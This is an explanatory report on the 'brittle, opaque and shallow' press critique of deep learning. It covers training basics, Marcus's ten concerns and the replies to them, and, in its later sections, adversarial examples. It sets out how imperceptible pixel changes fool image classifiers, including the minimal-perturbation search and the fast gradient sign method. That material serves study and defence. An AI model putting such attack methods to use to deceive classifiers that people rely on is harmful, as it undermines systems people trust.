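# Brittle, opaque and shallow: the press critique of deep learning, its evidence and the replies

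## What is a deep network, and how does it learn?

Deep learning is a method of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing rules for them to follow. These programs, called deep networks, label photographs, transcribe speech, translate between languages and, more recently, answer questions and write software. Researchers had the main ideas by the 1980s, but the method became the best-known technique in artificial intelligence only after 2012, once there was enough computing power and data for it to work well. From about 2016, journalists and the researchers they quoted began to criticize deep networks as brittle (a slight change to the input breaks them), opaque (nobody can see why they answer as they do) and shallow (they match patterns when they seem to be reasoning). These criticisms are hard to judge without knowing what a network contains and how training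 put it there.

### From input numbers to class scores

A network takes numbers in and gives numbers out. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of its pixels. Between input and output lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function that is not a straight line. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one alone. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … therefore puts out

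max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers before the last are the hidden layers. The last layer gives one score per possible answer, or class.

Take a network far too small to be useful. It has two inputs (the brightness of two pixels), two hidden units, and two outputs, a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Leave out the biases, let the pixels have brightness 1 and 0.5, and pick some arbitrary starting weights:

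- first hidden unit: 1 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves at 0.5
- second hidden unit: (−1) × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0
- cat score: 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 0.5
- dog score: 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1.5

A final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here that gives 0.27 for cat and 0.73 for dog.

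Without the bend in ReLU, any stack of layers would collapse into one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The textbook section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the example of the rule "if x then y, else z", for three true-or-false inputs. No single weighted sum can separate the true cases from the false ones, but a network with two hidden units can. One unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is 1 only when x and y are both true. The other computes max(0, z − x), which is 1 only when x is false and z is true. The output unit fires if either of them does.

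"Deep" refers only to the number of layers in a network. A single hidden layer can in principle approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough, but the required width may be impractical, and several narrower layers usually work better. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, writes in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the word refers to "a technical, architectural property" rather than a conceptual one, and his opponents have no reason to disagree. The name is not evidence for or against the idea that a hundred-layer network does anything worth calling deep thought.

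### How training changes the weights

Suppose the two-pixel picture above shows a cat. The network gave "cat" a probability of only 0.27, and training requires a measure of how bad that is, called the loss. Classifiers commonly use minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. Here it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31.

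To bring the loss down, training has to find out which way to move each weight. The gradient holds that information: for every weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. Each weight then takes a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

One could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for a single step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in two passes. A forward pass computes and stores the output of every unit, and a backward pass carries the error down from the top layer. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) set out the procedure in the form that became standard.

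In the cat example, the backward pass starts at the two scores. With softmax and this loss, the error at a score is the probability the network gave minus the probability it should have given: 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for cat and 0.73 − 0 = 0.73 for dog. The gradient for any weight is the error at the unit it feeds, times the number that weight multiplied in the forward pass. So the weight from the first hidden unit to "dog" has gradient 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.37. The error at the first hidden unit is the sum of the two score errors, each multiplied by the weight connecting the unit to that score: 1 × (−0.73) + 3 × 0.73 = 1.46. The second hidden unit output zero, so none of its weights change on this example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the other weights change as follows.

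| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel to first hidden unit | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| Second pixel to first hidden unit | −1.00 | 0.73 | −1.07 |
| First hidden unit to "cat" | 1.00 | −0.37 | 1.04 |
| First hidden unit to "dog" | 3.00 | 0.37 | 2.96 |

The network still gives the wrong answer when it processes the same picture again, but the probability of "cat" has risen from 0.27 to 0.35 and the loss has dropped from 1.31 to 1.04.

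Real training repeats this step many times, each time averaging the gradient over a batch of examples. A small network for reading handwritten digits, also from *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks*, has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and 10 outputs, with about 407,000 weights and biases in total. Training it with five passes through 60,000 images, in batches of 128, adjusts every weight and bias about 2,300 times.

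Training, rather than a programmer, determines what a hidden unit responds to. Rumelhart and colleagues showed this with a network that completed facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", it had to name Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, and nothing in the input marked nationality or generation. After training, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, and another encoded a person's generation. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and completed the other four correctly.

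### What a test score measures

Those four facts were a very small test set. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, called the training set, and a network with enough weights can do this partly by fitting accidental features of those examples. Developers therefore hold some examples back and measure accuracy on them. The digit network scored 98.4% on its training images and 97.0% on 10,000 test images. Fifteen more passes raised test accuracy to 97.7% but made the test loss much worse, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Loss can rise while accuracy improves if the network gives extreme probabilities to the answers it still gets wrong.

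A benchmark is a test that many groups share, with a fixed task, fixed data and a fixed way of scoring, so that they can compare their systems. The benchmark that established deep learning's reputation is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than fifty institutions had entered the annual contest built on it since 2010. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists its data as 1.2 million images for development, 50,000 for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and 100,000 for the test. The organisers keep the test labels on their own server so that nobody can train on them.

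Testing on held-out images guards against memorised answers, but those images still come from the same collection as the training images. A network's training distribution is the range and mix of examples it learned from, and a held-out test measures accuracy only within that distribution. With 10,000 test digits, the measurement is precise to about a third of a percentage point either way, but only for digits of the same sort. The 97% accuracy may not hold for digits photographed on a crumpled envelope. Marcus wrote that networks generalise well when there is plenty of data and the test data resemble the training data, so that new answers can fall between old ones.

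An early driving experiment, described in Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016), shows how the condition can fail without anyone noticing. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee by recording the view from a camera and his own steering. It drove well until it came to a bridge, where it swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He found only after long testing in the laboratory that the network had been using the grass at the roadside to tell which way the road ran. That worked on the roads it had trained on, so the network would have scored well in a test on more stretches of the same roads.

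### Three kinds of system

Critics have made the same three charges against systems that learn in different ways, and a charge that is true of one kind may not be true of another. In May 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, argued in the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* that no amount of data would let a deep network turn a description of a software product into its code. He had in mind networks that map each input to a target supplied by people. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a model that outscored 93% of human competitors in simulated programming contests, and models now routinely write working programs from a description. The OpenAI model was still a deep network trained by gradient descent, but the task and the training signal had changed.

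Image classifiers, the first target, learn from labelled pictures in the way described above. The one that set off the boom, now usually called AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest for Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had eight layers and 60 million weights. Five of the layers were convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the network can detect the same pattern anywhere in it. Paid workers on the web had sorted the 1.2 million training photographs into 1,000 classes. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards. The team added shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, because without them the network fitted its training set too closely. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses on 15.3% of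 test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *Eval Factsheets* gives a human figure of about 5%. Softmax spreads a total probability of 1 over the same 1,000 labels whatever the picture shows, so such a network cannot answer "none of these".

Language models, the main target from about 2019, need no labels. The input is a stretch of text turned into numbers, the classes are all the words or word fragments that could come next, and the right class is the one that did. The loss can be the same as in the cat example. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned this way from 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it wrote coherent paragraphs and could do some rudimentary translation, summarising and question answering, though nobody had trained it for those tasks. To produce text, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the input and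 runs the network again. At this stage a model only continues documents. To make it answer requests, developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then usually on scores from a second network that estimates which of several answers people would prefer. The critique is harder to test on language models because their training distribution is hard to determine. It is much harder to establish that a question is new to a model trained on a large part of the web than to check whether a driving network's training data included bridges.

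Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. They are language models given further training that rewards them for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 papers of the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The score rose with more of this training and with more time spent writing before the answer.

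OpenAI gave few details of the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first version, R1-Zero, began as an ordinary language model. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and simple programs checked whether the final answer was right (for code, by running tests) and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. Each attempt's reward was adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result determined how strongly training changed the weights to make that attempt more or less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all are in the right format, each correct attempt gets an adjusted reward of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown longer, with more checking and backtracking,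 although this training gave it no examples of either.

The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, and the format reward only on the markers. R1-Zero could write anything between the markers, and the text was often hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added training on thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, accepting a slight loss of performance. Training therefore partly shaped R1's reasoning text to be easier for people to read. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons, and showed them a summary written by a model.

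## What do critics in the press mean by brittle, opaque and shallow?

The press critique began with opacity. In October 2016 Nature published Davide Castelvecchi's article on the black box, which Scientific American also ran. The article is mainly about the problem Pomerleau faced after his Humvee swerved. He could see the whole network but could not find the reason for the swerve in it. A network spreads what it has learned across many weights, whereas a conventional database keeps each item in a known place, so no single weight holds the rule "follow the grass". Jeff Clune, then a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, told Castelvecchi that the people who make networks are "no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain".

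Andrea Vedaldi of the University of Oxford explained why this might matter outside a laboratory. A network might learn from old mammograms to predict which women will develop breast cancer, and then flag a woman who seems healthy. It could be right because it had picked up a marker no doctor knows about, but she would still have to decide about surgery without knowing what her risk factor was.

In 2014 Clune's team found that networks label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, and that the same patterns fool networks trained on different data. Castelvecchi's article took this brittleness as a sign that the black-box problem might be worse than people had thought. The inference is weak, because being hard to understand and being easy to fool are separate properties. For example, a spam filter that blocks every message containing the word "prize" is easy to understand and easy to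 fool.

Six months later, in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, Will Knight (2017) examined the same problem for MIT Technology Review from the perspective of people who would have to rely on these systems. His main example was Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 people. It predicted schizophrenia surprisingly well, although doctors find this very hard, and the team's leader, Joel Dudley, could not explain how. Knight argued that deep learning should not spread to medicine, finance and similar fields until it was easier for its makers to understand and more accountable to its users, because otherwise nobody could predict when it would fail.

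Both writers called the network a black box, but the people they quoted wanted different things from an explanation. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, wanted to learn what distinguishes one class of things from another. Dudley's doctors would want grounds for a prediction about one patient. Knight described software from Carlos Guestrin's group at the University of Washington that highlights the words in a message that most influenced a network's decision. That may help someone checking a single case, but it would help Innocente much less. Knight also noted that such explanations always simplify and may leave out something vital.

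### Marcus's ten concerns

In January 2018 Marcus included the complaint about opacity in a list of ten concerns about deep learning. The table gives each concern, an example or reason he offered, and the adjective it supports.

| Concern | Marcus's example or reason | Adjective |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People can learn an invented word, such as "schmister", from one definition | Greedy |
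| Shallow, with little transfer | A network that plays the Atari game Breakout fails when the paddle moves | Shallow, brittle |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy | Language networks treat a sentence as a string of words, not as clauses inside clauses | Shallow |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Systems find answers stated in a passage but not those that need background knowledge | Shallow |
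| Not transparent enough | Millions of weights carry no labels that people can read | Opaque |
| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | A network that predicts how towers fall has to approximate physics from pixels | Shallow |
| Cannot by itself tell cause from correlation | Height and vocabulary grow together in children, but neither causes the other | Shallow |
| Presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Brittle |
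| Often right, but not to be trusted | A captioning system took a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator | Brittle |
| Hard to engineer with | Good results in one setting guarantee nothing in another, and faults are hard to trace | Brittle, opaque |

The sorting in the last column is not Marcus's own. He called deep learning shallow and wrote of black boxes, but he used "brittle" for older, rule-based AI. He also recalled the 1973 Lighthill report, whose finding that the AI of its day was too brittle, narrow and superficial helped cause a collapse in the field. So at least two of the press's adjectives were already old when writers applied them to deep networks.

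The evidence for Marcus's ten concerns is uneven. Experiments supported some of them. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. The Breakout result came from Vicarious, a company developing a rival method, whose researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Other concerns had much weaker support. Google Flu Trends was a statistical forecast, not a deep network. Marcus wrote in 2018 that as far as he knew nobody had tried deep learning on everyday common-sense questions (if you stick a pin into a carrot, which of them gets the hole?), so he had no measured failure to cite.

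### How the words changed meaning

A month after Marcus's paper, Jason Pontin, a former editor of MIT Technology Review, combined the four adjectives in an essay for Wired that called deep learning greedy, brittle, opaque and shallow. He drew on Marcus but labelled the faults differently. Pontin used "brittle" for a network's failure on situations unlike its training examples, which Marcus had called "shallow." Pontin used "shallow" to mean that networks start with little innate knowledge and have no common sense about the world or about people.

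Marcus's use of the terms also shifted. In September, Quanta Magazine (2018) reported a study in which computer-vision systems failed a test that a child could pass easily. Marcus commented that it "reminds us that 'deep learning' isn't really that deep". But the finding was about recognising objects, so it fits Pontin's definition of "brittle" rather than "shallow".

In 2019 Pontin interviewed Marcus and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, for Flagship Pioneering's *Brittle, Greedy, Opaque, and Shallow*. Asked about "shallow", Marcus now said that deep learning picks up a sophisticated form of correlation, registering that two things tend to occur together without understanding why. His example was again Breakout with the paddle moved a few pixels. By then the same experiment had been used to support claims about transfer, brittleness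 (in Pontin's sense) and understanding. Brooks also gave "opaque" a new sense. Castelvecchi's sources had complained that scientists could not see into a network. Brooks said that people can rationalise what goes on in their thinking, whereas networks have no idea how they reach their answers.

This drift makes it hard to say exactly what the critique claims. A network that kept playing well after the paddle moved would refute what Marcus wrote in 2018, but it would not answer Pontin's point about innate knowledge. Marcus could also still say that the network had merely learned a wider set of correlations.

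The claims also became more definite as others repeated them. Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far". Tsimenidis (2020), discussing Marcus's paper in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, dropped that caution, writing that when networks have to go beyond their training data "their failure is absolute". Steve Lohr's New York Times article of June 2018, which the Las Vegas Sun reprinted, brought the case to general readers but got some details wrong. Lohr wrote that scrambling a handful of pixels could make the technology mistake a turtle for a rifle or a parking sign for a refrigerator. In Marcus's account, the turtle was a 3D-printed object and the sign had stickers on it. By October 2019 the fault was no longer news. Nature titled an article by Douglas Heaven *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* (2019) and summarized it with a line about researchers trying to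 fix the flaws.

### What would refute each charge

None of these articles gave a pass mark, but each charge can become a claim that an experiment could contradict.

Critics who call a network brittle mean that it loses far more accuracy than people do when someone changes the input in a way that people barely notice or easily cope with. A fair test would take a network and a group of people who score about the same on ordinary examples, make the same changes to the examples for both, and compare how far their accuracy drops. The network must not have trained on those changes, or the test would only measure how well it remembers them. If the network's accuracy dropped no further than the people's across many kinds of change, the criticism would be wrong. Jia and Liang's experiment is close to this test, but Marcus quoted no figure for people reading the same altered passages, and without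 one we can't tell how much of the fall from 75% to 36% is specific to networks.

Random damage and deliberate attack need separate tests, because a model's average score on blurred or snowy photographs gives little information about how it would perform against an attacker who searches for a change that makes it fail.

Critics who call deep learning opaque claim that nobody can say why a network gave a particular answer, even with every weight available. To refute this, researchers would have to identify something inside the network as the cause of an answer and correctly predict what the network will do on new inputs after they alter that cause. Success with a very small network would not refute the claim, because Tommi Jaakkola, a machine-learning professor at MIT, granted in Knight's article that one might understand such a network, but not one with thousands of units in each of perhaps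 hundreds of layers. Tsimenidis held that networks fail every standard of interpretability anyone might set, which is much easier to refute because meeting a single standard would be enough.

Testing Brooks's version would require a different experiment, in which the network would have to produce an explanation of its answer and the experimenter would have to check that the reasons given led to that answer. The check is needed because an explanation can be invented afterwards, and "rationalise", the word Brooks chose for what people do, often means inventing a reason in this way.

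"Shallow" has several meanings, and each needs its own test. If it means poor transfer, a system that learned one version of a game should fail at a slightly altered version, and the charge is wrong if the system can still play without retraining. If it means a lack of common sense, the test is a set of newly written questions like the one about the pin and the carrot, and the charge is wrong if the system answers them about as well as people do. If it means correlation without understanding, the experimenter has to separate the correlation from the cause. For example, Pomerleau could have tested his driving network on a road with no grass beside it, where a network that had learned to recognize the road itself would have stayed on it.

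A critic can always reply that a system which passes all of this still does not really understand. At that point no result could count against the claim, and it stops being a claim about performance. Marcus mostly avoided this. In 2018 he proposed tests of his own:

- watching any video and answering open questions about it, including what the characters want
- answering eighth-grade science questions that need inference as well as look-up
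- learning one game in a way that improves play at another with different images and equipment
- building tents or IKEA shelves with a robot that works from the instructions

He added that none of these tests was likely to be enough on its own. That is sensible, since developers can train for any test they know about, but it leaves open how many a system would have to pass before the critics withdrew their criticism.

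"Greedy" is the easiest of the four adjectives to test, because one can count the examples a system needs to reach a given accuracy. Marcus used translation to explain the charge to Flagship Pioneering. The records of the Canadian parliament supply a huge stock of matched English and French, he said, and the method fails for Swahili without a similar stock. Lohr reported that Vicarious had a vision system that used data 300 times more efficiently than deep learning. Part of the complaint no longer applies, because language models learn from unlabelled text, though they need a large part of the web to do it. By 2026 the critics' attention had moved from examples to money and hardware. In July Alex Reisner argued in The Atlantic, under the title *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster*, that the technology "does not scale", and he blamed it for a worldwide shortage of computer memory. Marcus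 (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, complained that training was "ridiculously expensive" and cited a reported $10 billion for one family of Claude models. The spending criticised in 2026 is not evidence for the 2018 charge of greed, because a system could learn each new task from three examples and still cost billions to build.

### One cause and a hybrid remedy

Marcus thought most of the faults had a single cause. Networks can interpolate between their training examples, but he argued that they cannot extrapolate beyond the region those examples cover, which he called the training space. He had held this view since the late 1990s, when small networks he trained to copy even numbers failed on every odd one.

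Several of the ten concerns seem to follow from a network being reliable only near its training examples. Such a network needs a great many examples, because they have to lie close together everywhere it will be used. It fails when a moved paddle, a new kind of sentence or a change in the economy takes it outside the region they cover. Engineers can widen that region, as the AlexNet team did by adding shifted copies of each photograph, but Marcus regarded this as a patch that helped more with images than with language.

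One weak point in the argument is the word "outside". An imperceptibly altered photograph is closer to the original, pixel by pixel, than almost any other photograph is, so if it lies outside the training space, "outside" cannot simply mean far away. The argument may also be circular if the only sign that an input was outside is that the network got it wrong. Marcus's example of odd numbers avoids that problem, because anyone could say before the test that the training data had included no odd numbers.

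Opacity does not follow from poor extrapolation, and Marcus did not claim that it did. A network might extrapolate perfectly and still be opaque. He wrote that it was unclear how much transparency would matter in the long run, since it might not matter if systems were robust and self-contained enough. On that view, opacity matters largely because networks are brittle, since people most need to see inside a machine when they cannot rely on it. Vedaldi's patient is an exception, because she would want to know what her network had found even if it were entirely reliable.

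Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by rules. A rule such as *f* = *ma* gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and he found this kind of generalisation missing in networks. A hybrid, now usually called a neurosymbolic system, would use a network to turn raw images or sounds into symbols and then use rules to reason about them. He conceded that symbolic systems had often proved brittle on their own, but pointed out that their builders had far less data and computing power.

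Some organisations were already funding alternatives. Lohr described Kyndi, a start-up that wrote its software in Prolog, a logic-based language from the 1970s. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had announced $125 million over three years, largely for research on common sense, and the Pentagon's research agency had proposed a programme of about $60 million with a similar aim. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, worried that deep learning was taking too much of the field's money and talent.

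Marcus expected less from training networks on unlabelled data, for example by having them predict the next frame of a video. Hinton and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, both favoured this approach. Marcus thought it useful, but he also thought the resulting systems would still need vast amounts of data and lack explicit variables. He saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Language models learn by the same kind of prediction, applied to words instead of frames, so their later record is a fairly direct test of his forecast.

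### The first replies

LeCun called Marcus's case "all wrong", and Hinton said that there was "no evidence" of an obstacle ahead. Neither remark addresses any of the ten specific concerns. Only months earlier, Hinton had told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and Marcus had quoted him as an ally. Hinton's two statements are compatible, because his worry, as Marcus reported it, was that backpropagation depended on labelled data. He could want a better way to train networks without thinking that networks themselves had reached a limit.

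Other defenders argued that more data and better training would be enough. This reply is more useful because it accepts that the failures are real and disputes their cause. In their view, a network fails on a moved paddle because its training data showed the paddle in only one place. Marcus could answer that training on every paddle height widens the range of inputs the network can handle without giving it a concept of a paddle, and that the next unforeseen change will break it again. If the defenders are right, networks trained on broader data should also improve on kinds of change that the new data did not include, whereas Marcus's answer implies that each improvement should stop near the limits of the added data. Brooks doubted that progress would simply continue. He told Flagship Pioneering that the next improvement would need new concepts, which arrive unpredictably and only every few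 decades.

Both sides had something to gain. LeCun worked for Facebook and Hinton for Google, companies that had invested heavily in deep learning, while Brooks and Marcus had just founded Robust.ai to build a different kind of software for robots.

Defenders of deep learning usually answered the charge of opacity by saying that people are opaque too. Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Castelvecchi that everyone trusts their own brain without knowing how it works. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat observed that doctors can give some reasons for a diagnosis, but that it takes twenty years to become a good doctor because much of what doctors know is not in books. Clune told Knight that even a reasonable-sounding account of one's own actions is probably incomplete. These replies are effective against Brooks, who held networks to a standard of self-knowledge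 that people may not meet. They are weaker against Knight, who accepted that people cannot fully explain themselves but thought that we have ways of judging whom to trust, because nobody in 2017 had comparable experience of judging when a network was about to go wrong.

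## How can a change too small to see alter a network's answer?

Knight's worry that nobody can tell when a network is about to go wrong applies most strongly to pictures that look ordinary. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network get it wrong. In the best-known cases the change is too faint to see, so a person who checked the picture first would have no reason to doubt the network's answer.

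### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave these images their name. They started with a photograph x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f is the label the network gives, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Finding the exact minimum is very hard for a deep network, so the researchers approximated it. An optimisation program adjusted the pixels to reduce both the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. It kept the network's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit fixed images.

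The search succeeded on every image and network tested. The resulting changes made AlexNet label a random selection of photographs as ostriches. They averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise is far less harmful. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, while designed changes about a sixteenth the size of that noise reduced accuracy to zero.

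Szegedy and colleagues also found that images made to fool one network often fooled others, an effect now called transfer. They split 60,000 training digits in half and trained three small networks. The first two learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. The third had the same layer sizes as the first but learned from the other half. The table gives the error rates of the second and third networks on test digits altered to fool the first.

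| Change to the digits | Second network (same training half) | Third network (other training half) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about that size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer is real, but at the smallest size it was weak for a network trained on different data, and it became strong only when the team enlarged the change by more than half. Still, a rate of 43%, against 2.7% for noise, is hard to explain if each network just has its own accidental flaws.

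Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. If so, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, even though nearly every test image would have one close to it.

### One step along the gradient

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that no long search was needed. If the backward pass of backpropagation continues all the way to the input, it also gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

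x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1, for each pixel.

Suppose the picture given to the two-pixel network at the start of this report, with brightness 1 and 0.5, showed a dog, so that the network's 0.73 for "dog" was right. The gradient is −0.54 for the first pixel and +0.54 for the second. An attack with ε = 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.9 and 0.6, which shrinks the gap between the two scores from 1.0 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.65. Both pixels have changed visibly, but the answer is still "dog".

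Two pixels are too few. While the second hidden unit stays at zero, the gap between the scores is simply 2 × the first pixel − 2 × the second, so the worst possible change moves it by 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. In general, a weighted sum of n inputs shifts by ε × (average size of a weight) × n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the average weight is only 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step the file can record, the score shifts by

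150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Suppose this score is the gap between "panda" and "gibbon", and it starts at 3 in favour of the panda. Softmax over those two classes gives the panda a probability of 95%. The shift changes the gap to −2.9 and lowers the panda's probability to about 5%. If each value moved up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.015. The designed change shifts the score nearly 400 times as far because every small step moves it in the same direction.

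Goodfellow and colleagues used a photograph of a panda as their example. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, the photograph looked the same, but GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

One photograph shows little about how often this happens. The reported error rates were very high, but they were for larger changes. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, a classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered handwritten digits, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of that size are easy to see, although people can still read the digits.

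### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the arithmetic above was the main explanation. A deep network is more complex than one weighted sum, but designers often choose ReLU and similar functions, which consist of straight pieces, because they make training easier. If a network behaves almost linearly for images close to a photograph, small changes to the photograph's pixels will add up much as they do in a weighted sum.

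Several of their results fit this explanation. The one-step attack is exact for a linear classifier and only approximate for a deep network, yet it worked on both. When they moved an image steadily along the attack direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer held over a wide range. This counts against the comparison with rational numbers, because the errors fill broad regions. It also helps explain transfer, since two networks need only have roughly similar gradients for the same change to cause errors in both. On altered digits that a deep network and a classifier without hidden layers both misclassified, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging out the quirks of individual networks did not remove the errors either, since twelve networks voting together still got 91.1% of the digits wrong.

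The weak point of this argument is its assumption about the weights, because a network with more inputs could learn smaller ones, and then the total shift need not grow. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested the effect of adding inputs, using image sets built to vary only in resolution. On one of them, the average squared change needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. More inputs did make the networks easier to fool, but the paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry itself, the structure of real images or something particular to deep networks.

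In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) mapped the set of images that a network confidently puts in a given class. They started with random noise, adjusted it until the network gave the class a probability above 90%, and repeated this many times. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the resulting images varied along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of one kind of thing vary along about 20. A region that spreads in nearly every direction comes close to every point, so any photograph is close to an image that the network confidently labels "gibbon".

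That number may be so enormous partly because of the method, since the samples started as noise, which varies in every dimension, while the photographs did not. But a network will still classify that much adjusted noise as a gibbon, which is a finding in itself. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, but this is a correlation, and a large region close to everything may be more a description of the weakness than its cause.

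### Patterns that people can't see

Neither account explains why training would give weight to faint pixel patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that it does because training rewards correct answers, and some patterns too faint for people to notice help predict the label. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the right label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the network classify ordinary photographs but misleads it when someone alters the feature.

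They tested the idea by training on wrong labels, in these steps:

1. Take a training picture from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Say it shows a dog.
2. Choose another class, such as cat, and alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. File the picture under "cat", though to a person it still plainly shows a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the result.
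5. Test the new network on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

A person who learned from such a set would learn nonsense, but the new network scored 63.3% on the clean photographs when the wrong classes in its training set were chosen at random. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The faint changes must therefore have carried information that networks use to recognize real cats.

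One objection is that the alterations might have added a little visible evidence for the new label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a second version of the experiment, in which every class got a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that relied on anything visible in these pictures would learn to call unaltered dogs cats, but the new network still scored 43.7% on unaltered pictures.

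This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs will tend to pick up the same faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures, the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network.

The title is too strong, though, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, because not all adversarial examples are features. Preetum Nakkiran had built some that did not use such patterns. They did not transfer to other networks, and a network could not learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and notes that the theory of useful patterns does not directly address them.

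### Features that share units

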